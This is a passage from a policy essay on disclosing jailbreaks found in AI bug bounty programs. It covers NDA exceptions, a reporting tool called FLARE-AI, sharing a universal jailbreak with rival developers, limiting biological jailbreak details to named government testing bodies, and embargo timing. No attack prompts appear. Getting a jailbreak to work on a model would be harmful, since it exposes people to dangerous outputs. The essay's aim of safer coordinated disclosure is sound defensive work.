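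Child safety experts suggested a stricter arrangement for illegal images, in which the evidence goes to a specialist authority and FLARE-AI gets a report without it. The same split would suit biological jailbreaks. Every recipient could get the general report, while only the affected developers and a government testing body would get the prompt and answers.

Bounty participants remain bound by their NDAs. A participant could prepare a FLARE-AI report on her jailbreak, but under Anthropic's published terms she would need the company's consent to send it to CERT/CC. The tool mainly helps people who have not signed an NDA.

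### A jailbreak that affects two developers

The narrower NDA would help the participant in the earlier example, who reported a universal jailbreak to one developer and then found that it also worked on a rival's model.

| What she wants to do | Under the narrower NDA | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt to the rival | Permitted | Whether the rival would punish her for testing its model |
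| Tell a government body | Permitted | Which bodies qualify |
| Announce that the jailbreak existed | Permitted after a fix or the set period | Whether one company's fix is enough |
| Publish a redacted answer | Unclear | Whether an answer is still "harmful" once she has removed the dangerous steps |
| Publish the full prompt | Barred | Whether the bar would ever end |

The exceptions would let her warn the rival and inform a government without asking anyone, which would settle the two questions that matter most for safety. Read literally, however, the government exception would let her send a working biological jailbreak to any state, including one that wanted a biological weapon. A developer would have good reason to define "government" more closely, and a list of named bodies, such as UK AISI and CAISI, would remove that danger.

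The timing of publication is harder. Suppose her developer fixes the jailbreak on 20 March and the rival has not replied to her. If one fix is enough, she can publish at once, and readers may try similar attacks on the rival's unprotected model. If she has to wait for both fixes, a rival that has signed nothing could delay her until the disclosure period ends. A clearing house would solve this by setting one embargo for all the affected developers. Without one, the NDA should let her describe how the first model failed once it is fixed, but require her to leave out that the jailbreak works elsewhere until the rival has fixed it or the disclosure period has ended.

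The developer running the bounty program can waive only its own rights, so a rival developer could still close a researcher's account for testing its model.

A researcher in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs would need the exception in both contracts. If only Anthropic adopted it, she could send OpenAI a jailbreak she first found on Claude, but OpenAI's NDA might still stop her from sending Anthropic one she first found on GPT-5.6. She also might not be paid twice. If the first developer shared her prompt with the second through the Frontier Model Forum before she reported it herself, the second could decide that her finding was no longer new.
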